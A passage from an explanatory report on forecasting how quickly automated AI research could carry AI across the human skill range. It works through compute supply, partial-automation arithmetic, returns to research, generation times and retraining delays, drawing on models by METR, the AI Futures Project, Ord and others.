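Turning money into compute takes longer. A developer can move chips from other uses into its largest run almost at once, or outbid other buyers for new chips, but either way it takes a larger share of a limited supply. Davidson's 2023 forecast for that supply drew on semiconductor revenue, the time needed to build a factory and the expansion of munitions production in wartime. He expected world spending on AI compute to double every three years after wake-up, and computing power per dollar to double about as often at first, which together give growth of about 1.6-fold a year. Cunningham and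 colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the industry has expanded faster than Davidson expected, well before robots could run its factories.

Chips also need data centres and electricity. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and that cancellations over three years total $85 billion. They also list power, capital and the size of the economy as possible limits. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it is 625 times as large after four years. Unless chips become cheaper very quickly, spending has to rise steeply just to keep g constant.

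### What can arrive during the crossing

The four-year example shows how much the delays matter. Physical compute and algorithmic efficiency each start at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. The table gives the crossing time for different delays after AI enters the human range. It assumes that better chips and more money eventually double the growth rate of physical compute. This is a generous assumption, because it means tenfold growth every year.

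| Delay before growth of physical compute doubles | Crossing time if algorithmic growth stays constant | Crossing time if algorithmic growth rises tenfold by the top |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 years | 1.6 years |
| 1 year | 3.0 years | 1.9 years |
| 2 years | 3.3 years | 2.1 years |
| 3 years | 3.7 years | 2.1 years |
| It never doubles | 4.0 years | 2.1 years |

AI help with hardware saves the most time when AI help with software is weak. With a delay of one year, faster growth of physical compute saves a full year if algorithmic growth is constant, but only about ten weeks if algorithmic growth rises tenfold. With a delay of two years and the same tenfold rise, it saves almost nothing, because AI has nearly reached the top by then.

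The delay for chips starts when AI becomes useful in chip design, which may be before AI enters the human range in AI research. Some of the resulting chips could then arrive early in the crossing. But if they are already in use at entry, g0 includes their effect.

During a crossing of two to four years, AI researchers can plausibly make algorithmic efficiency grow faster from the start. More spending can also make physical compute grow faster, mostly by giving the largest runs a bigger share of the chips that existing factories produce. AI-designed chips could add to that growth after the first year or so, which may be too late if the crossing is fast. Factories that AI helps to build will mostly matter after the crossing. A forecaster who wants to replace the constant rate should start with the case in which only algorithmic growth speeds up, and add faster hardware growth only if the crossing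 lasts long enough for AI-designed chips to come into use.

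## How partial automation of research becomes a faster pace

When only algorithmic growth speeds up, the crossing time depends on how much AI raises that growth at each point in the range. AI that does part of the research lets the same staff get more done, and the extra work produces more algorithmic progress. However, a large gain in labour can produce only a small gain in the pace of that progress.

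### From a share of the work to extra labour

Suppose AI does a share f of the work in a research project at no cost in time, and people do the rest. A project that used to need 100 days of human work now needs 100 × (1 − f) days, so the same staff can finish more projects in a year:

research labour, relative to no AI help = 1 / (1 − f)

If AI does 50% of the work, research labour doubles. If it does 90%, research labour grows to ten times its original size. Engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

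Extra automation increases research labour far more near the end than at the start. Going from 0% to 10% automation adds about 11%, while going from 80% to 90% doubles it. This is one reason to expect most of the acceleration late in the crossing.

The formula assumes that the work AI does takes none of the staff's time, but people still have to write instructions and check results. If that takes a tenth of the time they used to spend on the same work, 90% automation gives 1 / (0.1 + 0.09), or 5.3 times the labour instead of 10. At 50% automation, the same overhead only reduces the gain from 2 times to 1.8. The share f also has to be measured in the working time that people would have spent without AI. The share of code that AI writes can be much higher, because AI may write a lot of code that nobody would otherwise have written.

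No one has measured f well. Epoch AI notes that researchers have had to rely on proxies, such as compute growth or the length of tasks AI can complete. In a research note on a small forecasting model, METR puts f between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which implies 1.33 to 2 times the labour, and calls its inputs "basically educated guesses".

If AI already does half the research work when it enters the human range, g0 includes the resulting doubling of research labour, so raising AI's share to 90% multiplies that labour by only five.

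### From labour to growth

Algorithmic progress rises more slowly than research labour, because people and AI systems working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The parameter λ describes this loss. If λ is 0.5, progress rises with the square root of labour, so ten times the labour gives about 3.2 times the progress. The AI Futures Project's model uses roughly the same exponent for coding labour.

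In the four-year example, algorithms and physical compute each contribute 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. If the algorithmic contribution rises 3.2-fold and the physical one stays the same, total growth goes from 1 to about 2.1 orders of magnitude a year. The table shows the results for other values of f, compared with no AI help.

| Share of work that AI does | Research labour | Algorithmic progress (λ = 0.5) | Total growth |
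|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 75% | 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.2 times | 2.1 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10 times | 5.5 times |

Doubling research labour, as when a company's researchers get twice as much done, therefore speeds up total growth by only about a fifth. To double total growth through labour alone, algorithmic progress has to triple, which requires nine times the labour, or an f of 89%. If AI already does half the work at entry, a further ninefold increase requires an f of about 94%. If total progress has doubled, either research labour has risen far more than twofold or something else, such as more compute, has contributed.

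### Capability and efficiency

The formula also assumes the developer has as much AI labour as it can use. If AI can do 90% of the work and output rises tenfold, AI does nine times as much work as the whole human staff, which takes a great deal of compute.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats capability and efficiency as separate requirements. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks per unit of compute, counting only compute used to run finished systems, not to train new ones. Most earlier models combine the two into a single quantity of research labour, so enough weak researchers can always replace an outstanding one. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it would imply that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec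 Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

Each requirement sets a ceiling on research output. Let L be human labour and X the AI labour that the available compute can supply, measured in human researchers. Output cannot exceed L + X, however many tasks AI can do. If X is four times L, output rises at most fivefold, even when AI can do 90% of the tasks. Extending AI to more tasks then just spreads the same compute more thinly. The other ceiling comes from the tasks that only people can do. If more work on one task can't make up for less on another, this ceiling is L / (1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI can do, so even unlimited AI labour only doubles output at 50% automation. Tadepalli allows some substitution between tasks, which raises the ceiling. With the baseline value for substitution, 50% automation and unlimited AI labour would allow nearly six times the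 output.

Better AI systems usually raise both ceilings. Redwood Research guesses that ten times the effective compute gives a developer three times as many copies of an AI researcher, each 1.25 times as fast, in addition to the increase in skill.

Tadepalli then asks when progress would keep accelerating with human labour and physical compute held fixed. Two conditions must both hold:

efficiency returns = λη / β > 1

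capability returns = λμ / ((1 − ε)β) > 1

Here η is the percentage by which a 1% improvement in AI technology raises efficiency, and μ is the percentage by which it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. ε is how easily work on one task can replace work on another, and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. In words, each doubling of cumulative research effort must more than double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling that human-only tasks impose.

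When growth is steady, Tadepalli can estimate each return by dividing one growth rate by another. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, an estimate based mainly on the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithms of these figures (0.92 / 0.86) gives efficiency returns of 1.07, barely above the threshold.

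Capability is harder to estimate because there is no complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to more compute. Based on the lengths of METR's test tasks, each doubling would automate about 60% of the work that people still do. This gives capability returns of 3.45.

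The inputs are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew them at random 200,000 times, capability returns exceeded 1 in 85% of draws and efficiency returns did in 56%. Both conditions held in 49%. Tadepalli warns against treating 49% as a probability, since the data are noisy and come from different periods. The finding that efficiency is usually the tighter limit is more robust, holding in 80% of draws. Almost half of the uncertainty about the outcome comes from the rate of efficiency progress.

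Both this test and the threshold that Cunningham and colleagues use are stricter than necessary for a faster crossing. As long as compute supplies plenty of AI labour for the tasks AI can do, fast gains in capability can raise the pace, even if a shortage of AI labour would eventually slow it. The model also omits compute for experiments and gives no special role to AI that chooses research directions better than any human.

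### Coding first, then research taste

Those omissions are central to the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025. The model separates two skills. Coding determines how quickly a company can run its experiments, and research taste determines how much it learns from each one.

The first stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI system that can replace a company's whole coding staff. The original version of the model estimates when one will arrive by extrapolating METR's time horizon to the length the forecasters think such a system would need. It then adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for help from AI, and for the possibility that each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the last.

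In the second stage, AI progresses from automating coding to matching the research taste of the best human researcher, and can then do all the research. How long this takes depends on how good the Automated Coder's taste already is, how quickly taste improves, and how much automated coding speeds up research that still has to wait for experiments. These first two stages cover most of the human range. The third covers progress beyond that range, to superintelligence. Results for this stage range from a few months of very fast progress to a feedback loop that fades until developers add more compute.

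Taste affects the pace differently from ordinary labour. A company with ten times as many coders still has the same compute for its experiments, but choosing experiments twice as well has the same effect as doubling that compute. Lifland, one of the forecasters, initially assumed that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median one.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) has since measured part of this skill. It counts an AI system as having twice the taste of an expert if the system reaches the same score with half the serial experimental compute. In each of eight open-ended research tasks, the system designs experiments and interprets the results. A fixed coding agent runs the experiments, so coding skill does not affect the score. The human standard for each task is the best attempt by any expert who tried it. At least two experts tried each task, and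 24 took part in all. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans.

By this measure, AI may already match human experts in one part of research. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave the systems their research problems, and choosing a worthwhile problem also takes taste. That choice is harder to score because there is often no agreed answer. Anthropic built a benchmark from experienced AI safety researchers' preferences between research proposals, focusing on cases where the researchers agreed. The benchmark scored models on how well they matched those preferences.

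Better research taste can keep progress accelerating by itself only if taste improves faster than further improvements become harder to find. In the median case of the December model, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes AI's research taste about 19% better, but maintaining the same growth rate then takes about 24% more research effort. Taste therefore improves slightly too slowly, and if nothing else improves, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of the AI Futures Project's simulations, taste improves fast enough that each doubling takes less time than the one before.

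The outcome therefore depends heavily on how fast taste improves. On the model's scale, Lifland's median estimate of that rate was 2.1 and Kokotajlo's was 3.0. With Lifland's other assumptions, the break-even point is about 2.7, which lies between the two estimates. Lifland told a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog that this rate was by far the most important parameter for the speed of progress after the Automated Coder. Replacing Kokotajlo's value with Lifland's, and changing nothing else, lengthens the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years.

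In its December model, the AI Futures Project also corrected two assumptions about partial automation. It had implicitly assumed in its previous model that a constant twofold speed-up in software research would double the growth rate forever, although improvements get harder to find. It had also assumed that an AI system halfway to full coding automation, measured in orders of magnitude of effective compute, provides half the final speed-up on a log scale. This second assumption has the same form as a growth rate that rises by a fixed percentage with each order of magnitude, and the forecasters now consider it too optimistic for the early part of the range. Correcting both assumptions pushed the forecast date for automated coding about two years later, and allowing for limited experimental compute added roughly another year.

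### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. METR's model of February 2026 has eight, treats coding and taste as one skill, and does not use time horizons. Writing A for algorithmic efficiency, C for physical compute and L for human research labour, its two equations are

dA/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × A^(1 − β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C × A))^v)

The first equation uses the 1 / (1 − f) formula for labour, and α and ζ describe how strongly progress responds to labour and to compute. In the second, E is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the research, and v determines how quickly f rises after that. The second equation can also be written as

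1 / (1 − f) = 1 + (C × A / E)^v

AI's contribution to research labour thus grows as a power of effective compute. As long as it is small compared with the human contribution, which is set to 1, even several doublings barely change the total.

Applying the second equation to the four-year example shows how late AI's help comes. Suppose AI does a third of the research at entry and v is in the middle of METR's range, so effective compute must rise 17-fold to take f from 50% to 73%. Suppose also that λ is 0.5 and that growth in staff and compute just offsets the increasing difficulty of finding improvements.

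| Orders of magnitude covered | Share of research that AI does | Research labour relative to entry | Total growth, in orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 1.0 times | 1.0 |
| 1 | 53% | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
| 2 | 72% | 2.3 times | 1.3 |
| 3 | 85% | 4.4 times | 1.6 |
| 4 | 93% | 9.1 times | 2.0 |

The crossing takes about 3.1 years instead of four. AI's share of the research triples to more than nine tenths, but total growth only doubles, mostly in the second half. METR assumes an even weaker response to labour than λ = 0.5. In the middle of its ranges, α is about 0.2, so ten times the labour gives only 1.6 times the algorithmic progress. With those values, the crossing in the example takes 3.6 years.

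METR nevertheless forecasts rapid progress as compute, staff and automation all continue to grow. In its median simulation, AI does more than 99% of AI research and development by 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high, and algorithmic efficiency has risen by a factor of 1,000 to 10 million in most simulations.

Even gains that large do not require the growth rate to rise. METR starts from fivefold growth in algorithmic efficiency a year. At that constant rate, efficiency would rise about two-million-fold in nine years, near the upper end of the simulated range. METR describes the typical path as very fast but slower than exponential, because the growing difficulty of finding improvements outweighs the extra research output. In this model, AI help mostly keeps the growth rate from falling further.

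Some of this follows from deliberately conservative assumptions. In the model, AI approaches full automation but never reaches it, and work on one task can't replace work on another. Growth in human labour drops from a doubling every year to 10% a year after 2029, and compute growth slows from about the same time. The model also leaves out any separate effect of superhuman taste, which METR accepts could make progress after full automation much faster than predicted. METR could not test the model on earlier years because AI did very little of the research before 2025.

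METR's main criticism of the AI Futures Model is that the time horizon is too poorly defined to settle the parameter that determines whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier. Changing that parameter alone can move the Automated Coder's predicted arrival from 2028 to 2049. METR would rather estimate directly how much AI helps researchers.

### How the forecasts moved in 2026

*Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that a time-horizon prediction made in mid-January already looked clearly too conservative by early March.

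The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both now thought the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80%-reliability time horizon that an Automated Coder would need from three years of human work to one.

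Lifland's figure for the same requirement was 125 years. According to his reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, that disagreement accounted for only about 14 months of the gap between their dates. The effect is small because both expect the doublings to speed up, an assumption METR distrusts.

Later in the year, the AI Futures Project largely accepted the criticism. It kept the time horizon as one of three methods but gave most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In the simple version, the uplift minus one grows exponentially. METR's second equation produces the same pattern for research labour when effective compute grows at a constant rate.

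Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the part above one, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The part above one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Starting from a current uplift of 1.2 would take 33 months, and starting from 4 would take 13. The forecast is less sensitive to the current uplift than one might expect, but it assumes a constant doubling time. All three methods gave similar dates, slightly earlier than before. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, although the same people chose the inputs for each.

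An earlier Automated Coder does not by itself mean a faster crossing, since AI may enter and leave the range sooner. Other changes in the same update affect speed more directly, but in opposite directions. The AI Futures Project began simulating the training runs that developers need before they can use an algorithmic improvement, which made very fast progress less likely. But after seeing early results from Jaffe and Sherburn's evaluation, Lifland raised the estimate of how quickly AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and the estimate of a top researcher's advantage over the median one from 3.7 times to 4. With the other parameters unchanged, each doubling from better taste alone would then take only about 7% longer than the one before, instead of 20%.

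## When growth becomes hyperbolic and when it only accelerates

In most models of automated research, better algorithms supply more research labour, but further improvements get harder to find. Whether better research taste can keep progress accelerating by itself depends on the balance between these two effects. The usual way to weigh them comes from an economic growth model that Charles Jones published in 1995.

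### Jones's model with AI researchers

Applied to AI research, with A for algorithmic efficiency and L for research labour, the model is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here δ is the productivity of a single researcher, while λ and β again stand for duplicated work and for how quickly improvements get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

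If the number of researchers stays the same, this rate falls as A rises. When β is 1, for example, every doubling of A halves the rate. Steady growth therefore requires a growing workforce, and Jones suggested that technology had grown exponentially because the population had.

When research labour grows at a constant rate, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, settles at r times that rate, where r = λ/β is the returns to research. If r is 0.8 and research labour doubles every year, algorithmic efficiency eventually doubles every 1.25 years.

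Now suppose that AI does all the research. Ord traces the next step back to work by the computer scientists Ray Solomonoff and Hans Moravec. The amount of AI labour is the compute available to run AI researchers, C, multiplied by their efficiency:

L = C × A

Substituting this into the growth rate gives

growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β)

With compute fixed, only the last term changes, and everything depends on whether λ is larger than β.

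| Returns to research | Growth rate as A rises | Path of A over time |
|---|---|---|
| r below 1 (λ smaller than β) | Falls | Keeps rising, but more slowly than an exponential |
| r equal to 1 | Stays constant | Exponential |
| r above 1 (λ larger than β) | Rises by the same percentage with every doubling of A | Hyperbolic, reaching infinity at a finite date |

The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up, but the difference λ − β determines how quickly. If λ is 1 and β is 0.8, then r is 1.25 and the growth rate doubles after five doublings of A. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, r is still 1.25, but the growth rate doubles only after ten doublings of A.

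Papers differ in what they call r. Ord uses the letter for the exponent 1 + λ − β. His r and the ratio λ/β are both above 1 exactly when λ > β, and they are almost equal when β is close to 1, so the difference is easy to miss. But when λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, his r is 1.10 and the ratio is 1.25.

The step L = C × A also needs justification. It is straightforward if A measures how efficiently a finished AI system runs, since halving the compute each system needs doubles the number of AI researchers. But A here measures training efficiency, and better training makes researchers more capable, not more numerous. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gets the same equation for this case by assuming that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which it calls potentially questionable. The assumption could be too cautious if a great researcher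 is worth more than any number of mediocre ones. Similarly, Ord treats the version based on running efficiency as something of a lower bound, because it describes a "labour explosion" in which AI researchers become more numerous but no cleverer.

### The 0.39 example

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* illustrates this with a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages of the central estimates for three areas of AI research. These values give an r of about 1.39 and an exponent, λ − β, of 0.39. With that exponent, the growth rate rises tenfold after about 8.5 doublings of software quality. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the tenfold rise takes 17 months, after which five weeks bring as much progress as a year does today.

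Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite time of 4.5 / (1 − 0.76), or about 19 months. The formula therefore puts all growth beyond the tenfold point, which is unlimited, in the last two months. The first 17 months are still informative even if the last two are not believable.

The value of λ is odd, though, because a λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress, the opposite of the effect duplicated work would have. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, λ − β would be 0.28 and a tenfold rise would take 12 doublings. If λ were 0.5, the same rise would take about 24.

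Applying the exponent of 0.39 to the whole four-order range, starting from one order of magnitude a year, gives

g(x) = 1 × 10^(0.39x)

T = (1 − 10^(−1.56)) / (0.39 × ln 10) ≈ 1.1 years

The growth rate ends at 36 times its starting value, and the crossing takes little more than a quarter of the constant-growth estimate. This figure is better treated as an upper bound on the effect than as a forecast, mainly because it assumes that AI does all the research from the bottom of the range, where a weak AI researcher does only part of it. If AI systems were simply extra researchers supplying a share s of all research labour, a 1% rise in A would raise total labour by only s%. With human staff and compute fixed, growth would then accelerate only if s × r were above 1. For an r of 1.39, AI would have to supply at least 72% of the labour.

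The calculation also assumes that physical compute speeds up as much as algorithms do. If physical compute kept growing at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and only the algorithmic half followed the 0.39 path, the crossing would take 1.5 years. And it assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately. However, Jones's equation with fixed C leaves out the additional AI researchers that new chips could run, which makes the crossing look slower. This omission matters less near the bottom of the range, where people still do much of the work and where AI spends most of the crossing.

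### Why r can be below 1 in a fast crossing

AI can shorten the crossing by taking over a growing share of research work, even if r is not above 1. But r must be above 1 for growth to keep accelerating once AI does all of the work.

The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, A, always moves towards r times the growth rate of research labour. Suppose that r is 0.8 and A grows steadily by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Research labour must then be growing by 0.625 orders of magnitude a year. If AI takes over tasks quickly enough to double labour's growth rate, A's growth rate also moves towards double its previous value, or one order of magnitude a year.

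That source of growth runs out when no tasks are left for AI to take over. With compute fixed, AI labour then grows as fast as A, because only better algorithms add to it. If r is 0.8, the growth rate moves towards 80% of its current value, and this target falls as the growth rate falls. If r is 1.25, the target is always 25% above the current growth rate, so the growth rate keeps rising.

Cunningham and colleagues call the latter case self-sustaining acceleration, because it continues without any increase in human labour or compute. They distinguish it from two ideas that people often equate with it. Research is automatable when AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, which does not guarantee that growth accelerates. Their "intelligence explosion" is stronger than self-sustaining acceleration, since it requires capabilities to become infinite in finite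 time. Other researchers use that phrase for any AI-driven compression of years of progress into months, which does not require infinite capabilities.

When r is below 1, progress can take a long time to "fizzle out", as researchers often put it. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.625, r is again 0.8. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is growing by five orders of magnitude a year when automation is complete, ten times the starting rate in the four-year example. If compute is fixed, the growth rate then falls by about a quarter with each further order of magnitude of improvement. It takes eight orders, or a little over six years, for growth to slow to that example's starting rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year. Algorithms may hit a hard limit well before improving that much, but such a limit has nothing to do with r being below 1.

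In reality compute would probably not stay fixed either. If the compute that runs AI researchers grows by c orders of magnitude a year, AI labour grows by c plus the growth rate of A. With r below 1, algorithmic growth then settles at

r × c / (1 − r)

For c = 0.5, this gives 0.5 orders of magnitude a year if r is 0.5, two orders if r is 0.8 and 4.5 if r is 0.9. Growth approaches these rates gradually. With λ = 0.5 and r = 0.8, algorithmic growth needs almost two years to double from 0.5 to one order a year, even if AI does all the research from the start. Even so, the four-order crossing would take about 2.9 years instead of four. Physical compute keeps growing at its old pace throughout, and the feedback is never strong enough to sustain itself.

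r can also move from one side of 1 to the other. A self-sustaining acceleration may end at the next bottleneck, and computational and physical limits must eventually push r below 1. This affects the crossing time only if it happens before AI reaches the top of the human range.

### Acceleration without a singularity

In Jones's equation with AI labour, any lasting acceleration leads to infinity at a finite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord objects that this link between acceleration and a singularity depends on the form of the equation. In research, the growth rate need not rise by the same percentage with each doubling.

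The crossing-time integral provides a test. Instead of stopping at W, let the range extend for ever:

time to infinity = ∫ dx / g(x), from x = 0 to x = ∞

If this integral is finite, A reaches infinity at a finite date. This happens when g rises by a fixed percentage with each order of magnitude. If g instead rises by a fixed amount each time, for example from one order of magnitude a year to two, then three, then four, the integral is infinite. Growth then keeps accelerating and outpaces any exponential, but A remains finite at every date.

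Ord writes this second kind of growth as dA/dt = k × A × log A. He suggests it could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A, because they learn a little from one another. Total progress is then proportional to A × log A. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist closely associated with "the singularity", also preferred this form because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

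Over a finite range, a path without a singularity can be faster than one with a singularity. For example, the growth rate might start at one order of magnitude a year and reach ten at the top of the four-order range. If it rises by a fixed percentage with each order, the crossing takes 1.6 years, and the formula reaches infinity after about 1.7 years. If it rises by a fixed amount with each order, the crossing takes only 1.0 years, because the growth rate is higher in the middle of the range. When the first path reaches infinity, the second has covered about 22 orders of magnitude.

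Ord thinks the A log A case matters little by itself, because a small amount of duplicated work or extra difficulty would rule it out. His main objection is that an equation for dA/dt treats feedback as continuous, whereas real feedback loops run in steps.

### Generation time

Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time. He illustrates its role with a thought experiment that Solomonoff published in 1985. The speed of computers had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI researchers running on those computers took over improving them, each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast, so the next would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year and the third half a year. As the doublings continued, the total time would approach four years but never exceed it.

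What produces the singularity here is the shrinking generation time. If every generation took at least three months, only finitely many could fit into four years. Each would add a finite improvement, so A would be finite at the end, no matter how large the improvements were. Ord generalises this into a theorem. Growth in generations reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if

- the generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many of them to add up to a finite total, and
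- the improvements, added together, grow without limit.

A singularity requires both conditions. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies A by a huge and increasing factor. If it takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and there is a singularity even if the nth generation adds only 1/n to A.

Modelling the feedback loop in discrete steps also separates generation time from doubling time, which continuous models do not. If every generation takes three months but brings a larger gain than the last, the doubling time shrinks towards zero and growth is faster than exponential, but A never becomes infinite. Ord argues that strong feedback normally produces this kind of growth once the model includes those steps.

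He thinks it very unlikely that developers can push generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops through which AI can improve AI take anywhere from seconds (rewriting the software tools around a model) to decades (replacing the technology that prints the most advanced chips). The shortest loops improve only a small part of what makes an AI system better, so their gains would soon run out if nothing else improved. Each longer loop probably has a minimum duration.

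A minimum changes Solomonoff's example a great deal. With a floor of three months, the first four doublings take 3.75 years, just as before, and every later doubling takes three months. Computing speed then grows sixteenfold a year, a rapid but constant exponential. Ord expects an intelligence explosion to pass through similar phases if each generation improves AI by a fixed proportion:

1. Human researchers produce exponential growth at roughly the familiar rate.
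2. As AI takes over the research, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs.
3. Generation times reach their minimum, and growth becomes exponential again at a much higher rate.
4. Improvement runs into some ceiling, and growth levels off.

The ceiling may lie well below the highest possible intelligence. Ord's candidates for a lower ceiling include the limits of silicon chips, neural networks and the available training data. The ceiling or the minimum generation time lengthens the crossing if it takes effect inside the human range, but neither affects the crossing time if both take effect above that range.

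Ord warns that no observation over a limited period can show whether growth is heading for a singularity, because the answer depends on the whole path to infinity. If some measure of AI capability grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, the pattern could continue indefinitely without reaching a singularity. Forecasting a crossing time is easier, because the integral stops at W and the forecaster only needs to know how the growth rate behaves up to that point.

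### Training each new system from scratch

The longest unavoidable part of a generation today is the three-month training run. However much AI speeds up the search for better algorithms, training time could end up limiting how quickly new generations arrive.

Ord describes a reply by the researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who argue that AI systems could also improve the training process so that the next system trains faster. If they could do this repeatedly, generation times would keep falling. Ord adds that training time would eventually reach some minimum, and Eth and Davidson do not claim otherwise. Before then, the key factor is how much progress developers give up to shorten training.

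*Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought presents as a rough note, estimates how much retraining slows acceleration. Its best guess is that, with research fully automated and no retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. In Jones's model, this means λ − β is 0.2, about half the value in the earlier example. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, training must also take half as long. One more doubling of training efficiency achieves this if developers use it to train an equally capable system with half the compute, rather than a better one with the same compute. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, and acceleration takes about 20% longer.

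In the four-order example, with all growth accelerating from the start, if the pace doubles every five doublings, the crossing takes 1.8 years without retraining. Retraining extends it to 2.2 years. The effect of retraining is proportionally much larger in extreme scenarios. If a single doubling doubled the pace without retraining, it would take two doublings with retraining, and the crossing would take about ten months instead of five.

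This calculation assumes that training runs get shorter as research gets faster, and that developers can spread training across enough chips at once. If they can't, the delay could be much greater. Forethought used a simple numerical model to test a less favourable case. In that case, research becomes fully automated when a training run still takes 100 days and algorithms are already improving about ten times as fast as today. Developers then split the training compute equally between research and continual retraining.

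| Software doublings needed to double the pace | Time to infinity without retraining | With retraining, first run of 100 days | With retraining, first run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

With a 100-day training run, retraining makes the process take more than three times as long. In most of these cases, a software explosion lasting less than ten months looks unlikely unless developers have already shortened their training runs or can get large gains without a new one, for instance by fine-tuning an existing model or reducing the compute needed to run it.

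If automation is gradual, the milder estimate of 20% fits the crossing of the human range better, because developers would have years to shorten training as research speeds up. The numerical model fits a sudden jump to full automation, and it covers the period after the jump, which is mostly beyond the human range. However, a developer who uses an efficiency gain to shorten training can't also use it to make the model more capable. Competition for the most capable model gives developers a reason to keep training runs long, and the longer they keep them, the closer the delay comes to the larger figure.

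### How few generations a fast crossing needs

Fixed generation times rule out a singularity but still allow a fast crossing. If developers in the 0.39 example put a new AI researcher to work only at fixed intervals, the growth rate stays constant between those dates, at the level the last system produced. Every row of the table except the first describes growth that never reaches infinity.

| Time between generations | Crossing time |
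|---|---|
| None (continuous feedback) | 1.1 years |
| 1 month | 1.2 years |
| 3 months | 1.4 years |
| 6 months | 1.6 years |
| 12 months | 2.0 years |

Even with one new system a year, the crossing takes half as long as the constant-growth estimate. All these times rest on the same generous assumptions as the continuous case, especially full automation from the start. The comparison between rows is more informative than the times themselves. A three-month generation lengthens the crossing by about 30%, while ruling out feedback altogether would more than triple it.

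The three-month case still has one implausible step, because the last generation in the crossing works at a pace that would improve effective compute about 400-fold in three months. Capping each generation's gain at tenfold would lengthen the crossing from 1.4 years to 1.6. The cap turns the later growth into a plain exponential of four orders of magnitude a year, but it adds little time because most of the crossing is already over when it takes effect.

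In Ord's view, growth could be dangerous even if it did not accelerate during the crossing. If AI made progress ten times as fast and kept it at that rate, each year would bring as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade, but the shape of the curve would not change. The error in a constant-growth estimate would then come entirely from a starting rate that leaves out AI's help.

AI research skill could cross the human range quickly without a sudden jump in capability. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the assumptions behind Google DeepMind's safety plans in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They find it plausible that automated research will start a runaway feedback loop. They also assume that AI will improve without large jumps as long as compute and research effort increase gradually, but they set no limit on how fast it may improve in calendar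 time. Developers could then still test an AI system at each stage of the human range, though they would have less time between stages. Shah and colleagues conclude that AI itself may have to do more of the safety work.

The models describe growth in efficiency, but the human range is a range of skill, and the models don't specify how gains in one translate into gains in the other. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from broader skills that may respond less to algorithmic efficiency. Choosing a worthwhile research problem could be either kind of skill. If it responds weakly, effective compute may grow hyperbolically for a while and AI may still take years to match the best researchers,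 because the last part of the range would take more effective compute to cross than earlier progress suggested.

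## Whether scarce compute for experiments cancels the speed-up

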